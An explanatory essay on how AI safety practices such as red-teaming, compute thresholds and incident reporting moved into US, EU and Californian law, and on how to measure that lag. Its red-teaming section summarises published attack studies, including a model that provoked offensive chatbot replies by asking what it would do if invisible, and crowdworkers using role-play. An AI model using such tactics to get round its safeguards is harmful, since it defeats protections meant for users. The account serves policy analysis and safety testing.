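# How quickly AI safety research has entered law and policy

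## The four practices and the three laws

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause serious harm and what their developers can do to prevent it. Much of it is technical, but some consists of proposals for how developers should behave, such as attacking their own models before release or telling an authority when a model has done damage. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have written several of these proposals into orders and laws. The research-to-law lag is the time from a dated piece of research to a dated legal or policy text that uses its idea. It has varied a great deal.

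In July 2023 a paper on dangerous AI capabilities suggested that regulators could single out models trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^26 operations. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the European negotiations, quotes the passage. On 30 October, less than four months after the paper appeared, the president of the United States signed an order that used the same figure, although the match does not by itself prove that the drafters took it from the paper. Incident reporting took much longer to enter law. About five years passed between early proposals that AI developers share records of their failures and the California statute of September 2025, which requires some developers to report the most serious ones.

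### The practices

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make an AI system behave harmfully so that the developer can find the flaws before others exploit them. With a chatbot, testers mostly try false pretexts, role-play and odd phrasings until it produces something its developer meant it to refuse, and then they record what worked.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The model may never do so in use, but the result helps its developer decide what safeguards it needs. Red-teaming looks for gaps in those safeguards. The two overlap in practice, because a tester often has to get past a model's refusals to learn what it can do.

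A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. It is similar to the weight limit above which a driver needs a lorry licence. Heavy vehicles do more damage on average and weight is easy to measure, though a careless driver in a small car can also kill people.

Incident reporting means notifying an authority or adding a record to a shared database when an AI system causes harm or comes close to doing so. Restaurants report food poisoning to health departments, and pilots report near-collisions. Near-collisions are worth reporting because they are more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

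### Why the laws count computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. In floating-point form, a computer stores a number that is not whole as a whole number of fixed length multiplied by a power of a fixed base, so 0.0314 becomes 314 × 10^-4. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Each adjustment takes a great many FLOPs, and the training computation is the total across all adjustments.

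The total number of operations is easy to confuse with the number per second. The American order of 2023 uses both, setting a threshold of 10^26 total operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, meaning a set of linked machines in one data centre. A cluster with that capacity, running continuously at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold for models. It would reach the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 in about 28 hours. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of rules for advanced AI, defines FLOPs as operations per second, although the legal thresholds for models count total operations.

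Lawmakers regulate computation because they worry about what a model can do, and models trained with more computation have tended to be able to do more. As *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* observes, people commonly accept that risk grows with capability, but it is much less clear how to measure capability. Computation can at least be expressed as a number. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, by multiplying the speed of its machines by the number of seconds they will run. California's legislature evidently valued these properties. Its 2025 statute requires a state department to review the definitions every year and to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the calculation is, and whether outsiders can check it.

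*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* concludes that any fixed threshold will become outdated, because smaller models with more and better training data could already outperform larger ones in 2023. The European law therefore lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the threshold and apply the rules to models below it.

### The three laws

Most of this history concerns three legal texts. The table also includes the code of practice that accompanies the European text, because developers use the code to show that they comply with that text.

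| Text | Main dates | Legal force | Who must comply | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (United States) | Signed 30 October 2023 | Presidential order, resting partly on the Defense Production Act | Federal agencies; through them, developers of the most powerful models and owners of very large computing clusters | Secretary of Commerce, for the companies' reports |
| EU AI Act | Proposed 21 April 2021; political agreement December 2023; signed 13 June 2024 | Regulation, binding in all member states | Among others, providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for those that pose systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office, for general-purpose models |
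| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (EU) | Published 10 July 2025 | Voluntary means of showing compliance with the AI Act | Providers that sign it | AI Office |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025 | State statute | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces |

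According to the official record, EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*, the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the act on 21 May 2024, and the presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it on 13 June. The two American texts are most naturally dated by signature, so 13 June is the fairer date to compare with them. The choice changes a lag by 23 days. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* dates the political agreement to 8 December 2023, while European Sources Online dates it to 9 December.

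The AI Act's starting date is even more misleading, because the bill's age reveals little about when its contents were written. The Council of the EU dates the Commission's proposal to 21 April 2021, more than three years before the Act was signed, which makes it look slow compared with the others. But the 2021 draft hardly touched the models at issue here. It sorted uses of AI by risk, and expected the maker of an underlying model only to cooperate with the companies that built products on it. The Council settled its own position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, and still concentrated on high-risk uses. Parliament put duties on the makers of foundation models, the large models that other products build on, into its position of June 2023, and the agreement that December created the category of systemic risk. Under Article 51, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces,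 a general-purpose model falls into that category if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them above 10^25 FLOP. A research idea from 2023 could thus enter a bill proposed in 2021.

SB 53 also followed a more demanding bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He signed SB 53 a year later, as the California Governor's Office announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It requires the largest of these companies to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains no starting date, but a law firm's alert in the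 National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), gives it as 1 January 2026.

### Orders, statutes, codes and promises

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, so it can follow research quickly, but a later president can revoke it. A note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records that this one was revoked on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed. Most of the order concerned the government's own work, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector.

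A president can impose duties on private companies only by using a power that Congress has already granted. For its reporting duties, Executive Order 14110 drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president authority over industry for national defence. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or intended to. For cloud computing, it relied on emergency economic powers and told the Secretary to propose regulations under which American providers would report foreign customers who trained large models. Some of the order's commands required an agency to write guidance, others to impose a duty, and others only to begin making a rule, so an idea's inclusion in the order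 does not by itself show that any company had to act on it.

A statute binds people and companies directly, and it stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. It usually takes longer to make, since a majority has to agree on the wording. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to collect. Federal law can override SB 53 because it is a state law. The nearest European equivalent of a statute is a regulation such as the AI Act, which is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States" (*Article 113*), so no national parliament has to pass a further law to give it effect. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, more than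 a year after it was signed. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) put the start of enforcement another year later for new models.

A code of practice sits one level below a law. The AI Act states duties in general terms, and the code, written by independent experts, sets out concrete ways to meet them. Signing it is optional. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as an adequate means for providers to demonstrate compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other routes. The Commission has said that its enforcement for companies that sign will focus on whether they follow the code. Companies that do not sign still have every duty in the act and must prove compliance another way. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other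 means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. The code's status makes it hard to say when a testing method that appears only in the code entered law. The method is voluntary on paper, but most of the large developers have signed up to it and a regulator checks whether they follow it.

Voluntary commitments have no such statute behind them. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul; CSIS counts 20 signatories. A company that breaks its commitments may get bad press, but no authority can fine it for the breach. Voluntary commitments still matter to the lag because they can become the basis for statutes. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, that their reporting was uneven, and that a mandatory standard was therefore necessary. CSIS compared nine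 state bills, codes and company commitments and found that bills that mirrored existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

The length of the lag depends on which of these instruments count as law. The 10^26 figure appeared in the paper of July 2023 and was in an official text, the executive order, within four months. Legislation took about eleven months, and that law, the AI Act, uses 10^25 instead. California's statute, which uses the original figure, followed in September 2025, a little over two years after the paper, and took effect at the start of 2026. CSIS regards the executive order as the inspiration for the high thresholds in American state bills. If so, the figure passed from the paper to California's statute through the order, even though the order was revoked.

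## How the lag is measured

The lag for the 10^26 threshold is under four months or a little over two years, depending on which text stops the clock. A different starting point would change it again, so a lag means little without a definition of both its ends. The formula itself is a subtraction:

research-to-law lag = end date − start date

Each practice has two possible start dates. The proposal date is when a publication first proposed the practice for AI systems, and the method date is when a publication first showed how to carry it out or specified a number for the rule. For example, a recommendation that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities is a proposal, while a set of test tasks with scoring instructions is a method. The lag from the proposal date measures the full delay after the idea was published, and the lag from the method date measures how long governments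 took once they had something they could write into a rule. If a preprint came out before the journal version, the preprint sets the date, since drafters could read it from that day.

There are four possible end dates. The table applies them to compute thresholds, counting from July 2023.

| End date | What happens then | Example | Time since July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First government text | An official document, binding or not, adopts the practice for the first time | Executive Order 14110, 30 October 2023 | Under 4 months |
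| Enactment | A government or legislature signs or adopts a binding text | AI Act, 13 June 2024 | About 11 months |
| Application | The duty begins to bind developers | AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, 2 August 2025 | About 25 months |
| Enforcement | An authority can penalise a breach for the first time | The same rules, for new models, August 2026 | About 37 months |

The executive order also counts as an enactment because it bound federal agencies. The table includes any threshold, so Europe's counts even though its number is lower. If only a threshold of 10^26 counted, Europe would be excluded and the next enactment after the order would be California's.

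Because the lag has two possible start dates and four possible end dates, one practice can have eight lags in a single jurisdiction. Recording the dates separately shows where the delay occurred. If a duty took three years to enact and a month to apply, most of the delay was in the legislature. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) proposes a similar division for AI that controls robots and other machines, with one measure for delays in reporting and another for how long institutions take to respond.

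### Negative lags

A lag is negative when the end date falls before the start date, meaning the law came before the research it relies on. Suppose researchers propose outside audits of AI models in 2020, a legislature requires them in 2023, and the first workable audit procedure appears in 2025. The lag is three years measured from the proposal and minus two years from the procedure. From 2023 to 2025, the law requires developers to have audits that nobody knows how to do properly.

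The lag is negative when a rule depends on a technical solution that researchers cannot yet supply. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical research that AI governance needs, gives examples of such rules from the European Union, the United States and China. The lag becomes more negative each day until a method appears, so it has no final value before then.

Medicine has had the same problem. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed studies of how long health research takes to reach patients. One of those studies, on heart attack treatments, found that clot-dissolving drugs became a standard recommendation six years after a review of the evidence supported them, while doctors gave lidocaine preventively for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. A short lag, or a negative one where practice comes before evidence, is therefore not always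 good. Morris and colleagues argue for optimising lags, since some delay is necessary to check that a treatment is safe.

### Choosing the start with hindsight

Someone who starts with a law and searches backwards will nearly always find an earlier precursor. In medicine, this kind of search has produced very long lags. One study in the review by Morris and colleagues traced the origins of major advances in heart and lung medicine and found a lag of 306 years for the electrocardiogram. Another started from very highly cited papers and looked for the first description of each treatment. For the middle half of its cases, the gap between first description and first specific use ranged from 0 to 221 years.

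The opposite mistake is to pick a recent paper that resembles the law without looking for earlier ones, which makes the lag too short. Both mistakes are easy to make in good faith, because the person choosing the start date already knows what became law. The words "for AI systems" in the definition of the proposal date help a little, since they rule out centuries of inspections and decades of security tests on ordinary software. But if an early paper mentions in passing that developers should share their failures, and a later one sets out who should report what to whom, two careful people could still disagree about which paper made the proposal. It helps to fix the definition before looking for candidates, and to give the lag from the method as well.

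### Ideas that never became law

All four practices became law, so their lags can be measured. Other proposals never became law, so the average lag among adopted ideas doesn't show how soon a new idea is likely to be adopted. For example, if ten ideas appear in the same year and governments adopt two of them two years later, the average lag is two years, even though the other eight have not been adopted and most of them may never be.

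Nobody has a complete list of AI safety proposals, so the share that became law is unknown. Citations give a rough idea of how often research of any kind reaches policymakers. The Overton database records the research cited in policy documents from governments, international organisations, think tanks and charities. In *Science cited in policy documents*, Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) searched those documents' reference lists for 18,343,140 publications from 2010 to 2019 and found that 3.9% had been cited at least once. The share was 12.34% in the social sciences and humanities, and 0.93% in mathematics and computer science, the group closest to technical work on AI.

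These percentages depend heavily on the database. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) also used Overton but compared it with a different index of research, and found nearly 4.98%. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* that two earlier studies, using policy documents from another provider, Altmetric, found 0.32% and 1.12%. The highest figure is more than fifteen times the lowest, although the studies also covered different years.

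The baseline of Fang and colleagues is probably too low for AI safety in one respect and too high in another. They counted only publications that have a DOI, a permanent digital identifier, and appear in the Web of Science, an index of journals and conference proceedings. That leaves out most preprints, on which AI policy relies a good deal. It also makes conference papers, the usual outlet for computer scientists, look less influential, since only about 0.4% of them had a policy citation, against 8% of review articles. Policymakers seem to prefer summaries, so they may cite a review published years after the original idea. The baseline is probably too high because these studies count a citation in a think tank's report the same as one in a government's, and neither is a law. The share of papers used in drafting statutes must be much smaller than the share cited in any policy document.

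### Laws that have not yet taken effect

In the study by Fang and colleagues, policy documents had cited 6.47% of the publications from 2010 but only 0.78% of those from 2019. The data ended in June 2020, so a paper from 2019 had at most eighteen months to attract a citation. The lower rate therefore does not mean that research had become less useful.

Statisticians call this problem right-censoring. Observation stops before the event happens, so the wait is known only to be longer than the time observed. A patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends, for example, has survived for at least the length of the trial. Similarly, a proposal from 2021 that is not yet law has a lag of at least five years. A law that has passed but does not yet apply has a known lag to enactment and a censored lag to application, even if the text gives a starting date, because the legislature can still postpone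 it.

It is better to keep unfinished cases in the data as "at least" figures and report the median lag, the middle value when all cases are ranked by length. Leaving unfinished cases out makes the average too short because they are disproportionately the slow ones. Treating today as their end date also makes it too short. The median does not depend on how slow the slowest cases turn out to be, but more than half of the cases must have finished before it can be calculated.

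Censoring can also make uptake appear to accelerate. An idea from 2023 that is law by October 2026 must have taken less than four years. In *Overton*, Szomszor and Adie (2022) plotted when policy documents cited research articles. Citations peaked seven years after publication for articles from 2005, four years for those from 2010 and two years for those from 2015. Szomszor and Adie suspect that this pattern comes from the growth of their database, which holds many more recent documents than old ones. The articles from 2015 had also had little time to peak any later.

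### How much the choices matter: a worked example

In 2026 an analyst posted a study of regulatory lag on an online forum. It measures the time from the unveiling of a new AI capability to a law that responds to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this gap between the best systems, which improve from month to month, and major legislation, which typically takes years. The research-to-law lag starts instead when somebody publishes a safeguard, which can be years before or after the unveiling. The study's results therefore don't estimate how quickly research enters law, but they illustrate well how much any lag depends on its definitions.

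The scheme uses three dates. T0 is the announcement of the capability, T1 is the first time a government formally recognises it, and T2 is the first binding rule. The recognition lag is T1 − T0, the response lag is T2 − T1, and the total lag is T2 − T0. The author applied the scheme to six milestones, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, autonomous vehicles and the protein-prediction system AlphaFold 2. The data cover the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China from 2017 to the end of 2025.

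China was the fastest on every milestone for which the author could complete the measurement, but the post gives two medians for China's total lag, 10.2 months and 31 months. The longer one comes from what the author calls a "collapsed milestone analysis", which most likely means that the author counted milestones answered by the same regulation as one case. The post gives China's lag as 8.5 months for ChatGPT and 5.0 months for GPT-4. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, so both periods end in mid-August 2023 and the same regulation accounts for both short lags.

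Merging two milestones into one case can more than double the median lag without any change in a country's laws. Suppose a country responds to four milestones after 5, 8.5, 12 and 40 months, and has still not responded to a fifth after 60. The median is 12 months. Merging the two quickest into one case of 8.5 months leaves four cases and raises the median to 26 months, halfway between 12 and 40.

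The choice of end date matters as much. ChatGPT came out 373 days before the political agreement on the AI Act, 561 days before the Act was signed, and 976 days before its rules for general-purpose models began to apply. The post uses the 373-day lag to compare how quickly governments reacted to ChatGPT. Its lower figure for the European Union's median, 32.1 months, matches the 976-day lag. It gives no median for the United States or the United Kingdom because too few of the milestones had a binding rule by the end of 2025.

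The recognition lags are the least convincing part. The post treats the Commission's draft of April 2021 as recognition of ChatGPT, 19 months before ChatGPT existed, and counts the resulting negative lag as foresight. Yet it also acknowledges that legislators added the relevant rules only after ChatGPT appeared. One person chose the milestones and which document counted as a response to each, so someone else working from the same laws might well produce a different ranking.

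### Evidence that research influenced a law

All these measurements assume that the idea in the law came from the research. Often the only evidence is that the two resemble each other. A paper and a statute can match because the drafters read the paper, because both are based on an older source, or because their writers attended the same meetings. Murat and colleagues quote a definition of research impact that requires influence "to be demonstrated rather than assumed".

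Citations are the easiest evidence to find. A citation in a policy document shows that someone involved in the document knew of the research, though perhaps only as background. In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) looked for policy documents that explain a scientific paper, to train language models to write them. They assembled 140,000 pairs of a document and a paper it cited, using only documents that cited at most three papers. A language model then judged whether each document was centred on the paper, and the filtering left 639 pairs, fewer than one in two hundred. This test is too strict to measure influence, because a document can depend on a paper without being about it, but the result suggests that most citations do not indicate adoption.

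Szomszor and Adie checked citations against what researchers reported. British funding councils ask the researchers they support to declare any influence on policy. Across 67,702 projects, the correlation between declared influence and citations in Overton was 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. It ranged from 0.22 for the environmental research council to 0.66 for the council that funds engineering and the physical sciences. Researchers have an incentive to declare influence, so neither measure is a fully reliable check on the other.

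The absence of a citation proves even less. Murat and colleagues examined 17.5 million policy documents and found that only 7.7% cited any scholarship. Statutes rarely have a bibliography, so tracing research into law usually requires committee reports, impact assessments and records of who advised the drafters.

A record naming a researcher as an adviser shows that the researcher had access to the people writing the law. It does not show which of the researcher's ideas they used, or whether they asked for advice after they had made up their minds. Copied wording is better evidence if the wording is unusual. Two people might independently settle on a round number such as 10^26, but they are unlikely to write the same long definition with the same odd exception. A drafter's testimony is the most direct evidence, and it can explain why one proposal won over another. But drafters forget things,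 and some have reason to present a political bargain as the result of careful reading.

Several of these signs together are much stronger evidence of influence than any one alone. If a drafter names a paper, its author advised the committee and the statute repeats its definition, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Even so, the legislature might have adopted something similar without the paper. Advisers also often share their work before they publish it, in which case the influence began before the official start date and the measured lag is too short.

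### Medicine's seventeen years

The claim that evidence takes 17 years to reach clinical practice is a poor guide, although people who work on health research often repeat it and it is probably the best-known research lag in any field. Morris and colleagues found 23 papers that measured delays in health research, but few were comparable. A later study, *How long does biomedical research take?*, makes the same criticism of the three best-known estimates of 17 years, which cover overlapping but different parts of the process.

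One of the three estimates of 17 years came from adding up studies that each covered a different stage. One stage was estimated to take 6 to 13 years, and when Morris and colleagues allowed for that range, the total became 17 to 23 years. Another estimate came from tracing advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of citations, which gave 13 years for one treatment, 21 for another and 17 for the other three. The last was for the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, which averaged 12 years, with 17 at the top of the range. The three agreed largely by coincidence, but their agreement made the number seem authoritative.

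The assumed length of the lag affects estimates of the return on research. Economists estimated that the health benefits of British research on heart disease amounted to a return of 9% a year, assuming a lag of 17 years. With a lag of 10 years the return was 13%, and with 25 years it was 6%.

A closer medical equivalent of the research-to-law lag is the time from a publication to an official guideline that uses it. In one British study that Morris and colleagues include, the median was 8 years and the range was roughly 0 to 49. Szomszor and Adie found a similar lag for policy documents in general, where the average cited work was about 10 years old. They deleted every case in which a document appeared before the research it cited, assuming the dates were wrong, so their average includes no negative lags.

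A lag of four months or even five years for an AI safety practice looks short beside these figures. Part of the difference may be real, because governments can move quickly when they believe a matter is urgent. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines how vaccine research that might have taken 17 years could take 17 months. But the medical studies cover decades of research, and AI safety is too young to have produced many long lags. If a proposal from 2016 becomes law in 2036, its lag will be 20 years, but current averages can't include it.

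## Red-teaming: from laboratory practice to legal definition

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a review from Carnegie Mellon University, traces the main ideas of red-teaming back hundreds of years to warfare and religious settings. By the 1960s the United States military was using "red team" for people who modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and "blue team" for those who represented the United States. In computer security, a red team imitates an attacker to find weaknesses in an organisation and its systems, such as a badly configured server or an employee who gives a password to a stranger on the phone.

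In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April 2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues made ten recommendations to help outsiders check what AI developers claim about their systems. One was that developers run red-team exercises and share their tools and best practices; a separate one covered sharing incidents. Developers need some way to find out whether their systems are as safe as they say, and people who did not build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. Brundage and colleagues also suggested a community of professional testers working across companies, which would spread the cost and help smaller developers, but they warned that testers who all used the same approach could all miss the same flaw.

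The proposal contained no procedure for testing a model. Brundage and colleagues wrote that best practices were still in their early stages and that few AI developers knew much about threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). They also noted that a growing number of companies already had red teams. The proposal's ideas came out of a workshop in April 2019, so April 2020 is a late date to choose for the proposal.

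### Two experiments on language models

In February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, which used one language model to write test questions for another. Earlier testers had mostly written their questions by hand, which was expensive and limited the variety of failures they could find. Perez and colleagues gave a model the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue until they had half a million different questions. They put these to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a smaller model judged whether each reply was offensive. It flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%.

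The researchers then rewarded the questioning model for provoking offensive replies. The most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had learned that asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often worked. A high success rate can therefore come from finding one flaw thousands of times. The results also depend on the judging model, which can miss harmful replies or flag harmless ones. Perez and colleagues presented the method as a complement to human testers, who tended to find different failures. In a comparison set written by paid testers, 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the model's first batch.

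Six months later, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described an experiment with human attackers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The company paid 324 American crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to try to get a chatbot to say harmful things. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, each in four versions with different safety measures.

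One version was trained on human feedback by rewarding replies that a scoring model judged helpful and harmless. By the scoring model's ratings, this version became harder to attack as it grew larger, while size made no clear difference to the others. The hardest version to attack generated sixteen replies each time and showed only the two least harmful, though it often avoided harmful replies by being evasive.

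The experiment also showed that success was hard to measure. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks and rated them on the same scale. Their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they left out the attackers' ratings. Crowdworkers could also lack the expertise to judge their results. One who obtained instructions for a bomb could not necessarily tell whether they would work. Anthropic's staff found attacks missing from the published data, such as asking the model to play a malevolent character. Ganguli and colleagues ended with open questions, including who should do the red-teaming and what counts as a successful attempt. Both of these were still unresolved when the United States government adopted the practice less than a year later.

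Both experiments built on earlier work. In 2021, other researchers published conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots, and Perez and colleagues used these conversations to train their judging model. Counting that work as the first method could move the method date back by up to about a year from February 2022, the date of the first large experiment that went beyond hand-written tests.

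### From company promises to a presidential order

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that their own staff and outsiders would red-team their new models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists five areas that need significant attention: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyberattacks; a model's use of tools and control over physical systems; its ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. The promises covered only models more powerful than any already released, so GPT-4 was exempt. The document describes testing, including red-teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the companies promised to do research on it. According to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), a news report from the same day, the commitments do not specify who will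 audit the systems or hold the companies accountable.

Three weeks later, members of the public could try red-teaming themselves at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Mislove (2023), writing as an official in the White House science office, called it the first public red-teaming event for language models in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*. Competitors attacked the models with words instead of the code hackers usually use (Michigan Public, 2023). They sent and received 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations over two and a half days, according to the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. That is about nine messages per conversation, too few for a patient attack. The White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of members of Congress, received the data, Crouse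 (2023) reports in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. CyberScoop reported that the exercise showed wide gaps in the models' safety systems and suggested that a red-teaming industry would be hard to build.

Executive Order 14110 followed in October and gave red-teaming a legal definition. The text in the Federal Register defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Brundage and colleagues had written of a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a plan, organization, or technical system". Both texts then mention dedicated "red teams" that adopt an attacker's methods. The wording is too similar to be a coincidence, although both definitions could come from an older text on computer security.

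The drafters kept the attacker's methods but dropped plans and organisations from the definition, and with them questions such as whether an employee could steal a model. The order still defines an AI system broadly enough to include hardware and applications as well as the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises a similar narrowing in practice, arguing that AI red teams look for technical flaws in models when they should examine whether a whole solution is sound. The order's definition is nonetheless wider than much security testing, because it includes discriminatory outputs and unintended behaviour.

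The industry uses yet another definition. *STAR* (2024), which describes a method for testing language models, adopts the definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. That definition includes the search for "harmful capabilities", so a company could use "red-teaming" for both an attack on a chatbot's refusals and a test of what the model knows about viruses.

The order's reporting duty covered red-teaming results and was due within 90 days, but the guidance on how to test was not due for 270. In the months between, companies had to report any tests they had conducted related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. These subjects closely follow four of the five areas in the July commitments and omit the fifth, bias.

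The order did not require any company to carry out a test, so a developer that had done no red-teaming had no results to report. The reporting duty ended with the order in January 2025.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency responsible for the guidance, published its generative AI profile in July 2024, the month of the deadline. The profile supplements NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and covers red-teaming among other practices. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that teams typically match their planned attacks to items in the profile, then record the failures, the fixes and the results of retesting. This makes their work easier to check, but it does not give regulators a standard for how many failures are acceptable.

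### What the European and Californian laws require

The EU AI Act goes further than the American order because it requires the testing itself. Under Article 55, providers of systemic-risk models must conduct and document adversarial testing. The act does not define adversarial testing, though an annex gives red-teaming as an example. It also leaves the choice of testers largely to the developer because, as CSIS points out, it does not mandate third-party evaluations. The July 2025 code of practice lists red-teaming as one of several methods for evaluating a model.

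California's SB 53 does not require red-teaming. Large developers can choose which assessment methods to describe in their safety frameworks, but one that promises red-teaming in its framework must do it. In July 2025, according to CSIS, legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote, so developers need only disclose whether they used one. New York's legislators also dropped such a requirement from their law on frontier models, while Illinois kept it in a more recent law.

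| Text | Must the developer red-team? | Who tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Yes, but only by promise | Staff and outsiders, including independent experts |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | No, but it must report results | Not fixed; "often" in collaboration with developers |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | Yes, for systemic-risk models | No third party required |
| SB 53, September 2025 | No | Developers disclose any use of outside evaluators |

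None of these texts specifies how long the testing should last or what result counts as a pass. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) offers a five-level scale for grading such provisions, from no mention of red-teaming to comprehensive requirements with specific methods and scenarios. The executive order would probably reach the middle level, which is for laws that mention red-teaming and give some guidelines. SB 53, the newest of the four, would be near the bottom.

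### Did the mandate come too early?

In January 2024, Feffer and colleagues asked whether a practice as loosely defined as red-teaming could support regulation. They accepted that companies might use it well in private, but objected that regulators and companies were treating it as an answer to every worry about AI. They argued that this came close to "security theater", precautions that reassure people without making them safer.

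The evidence included six exercises by companies and at DEF CON. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Testers short of time chose harms that were easy to provoke, so the harder ones could remain untested. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. The exercises could still be useful, because a developer can fix a fault before release, and in every case the testers found problems that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But companies often gave no details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether they had worked.

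Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers and found that "red-teaming" covered very different activities, from typing prompts by hand to tampering with a model's training data. Of these papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 were devoted to harms that almost everyone rejects, such as leaks of private information. A company could satisfy a general duty to red-team with work on either kind of harm.

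Defenders of an early mandate can reply that standards follow once the law requires them. The executive order set NIST a deadline, and NIST published guidance in the month it fell due. Voluntary effort had not produced a common method before then, even though 98% of respondents in a survey of leading AI laboratories, cited by Feffer and colleagues, agreed that such laboratories should commission external red teams before releasing powerful models. Ganguli and colleagues had explained part of the difficulty in 2022, writing that most organisations have strong reasons to keep their findings private. Feffer and colleagues concluded that the many interpretations of "red-teaming" called for more guidance and requirements from above. They drew up a list of questions for testers to settle before, during and after an exercise, starting with which version of the model they are testing and which risks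 they are looking for.

The reply is convincing about guidance but weaker about standards. Six months after NIST's profile appeared, Microsoft's testers still saw many open questions about how to conduct red-teaming, as they reported in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which covers more than 100 products. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, praises the greater rigour of the 2024 contest at DEF CON but asks whether companies do much more than try out prompts.

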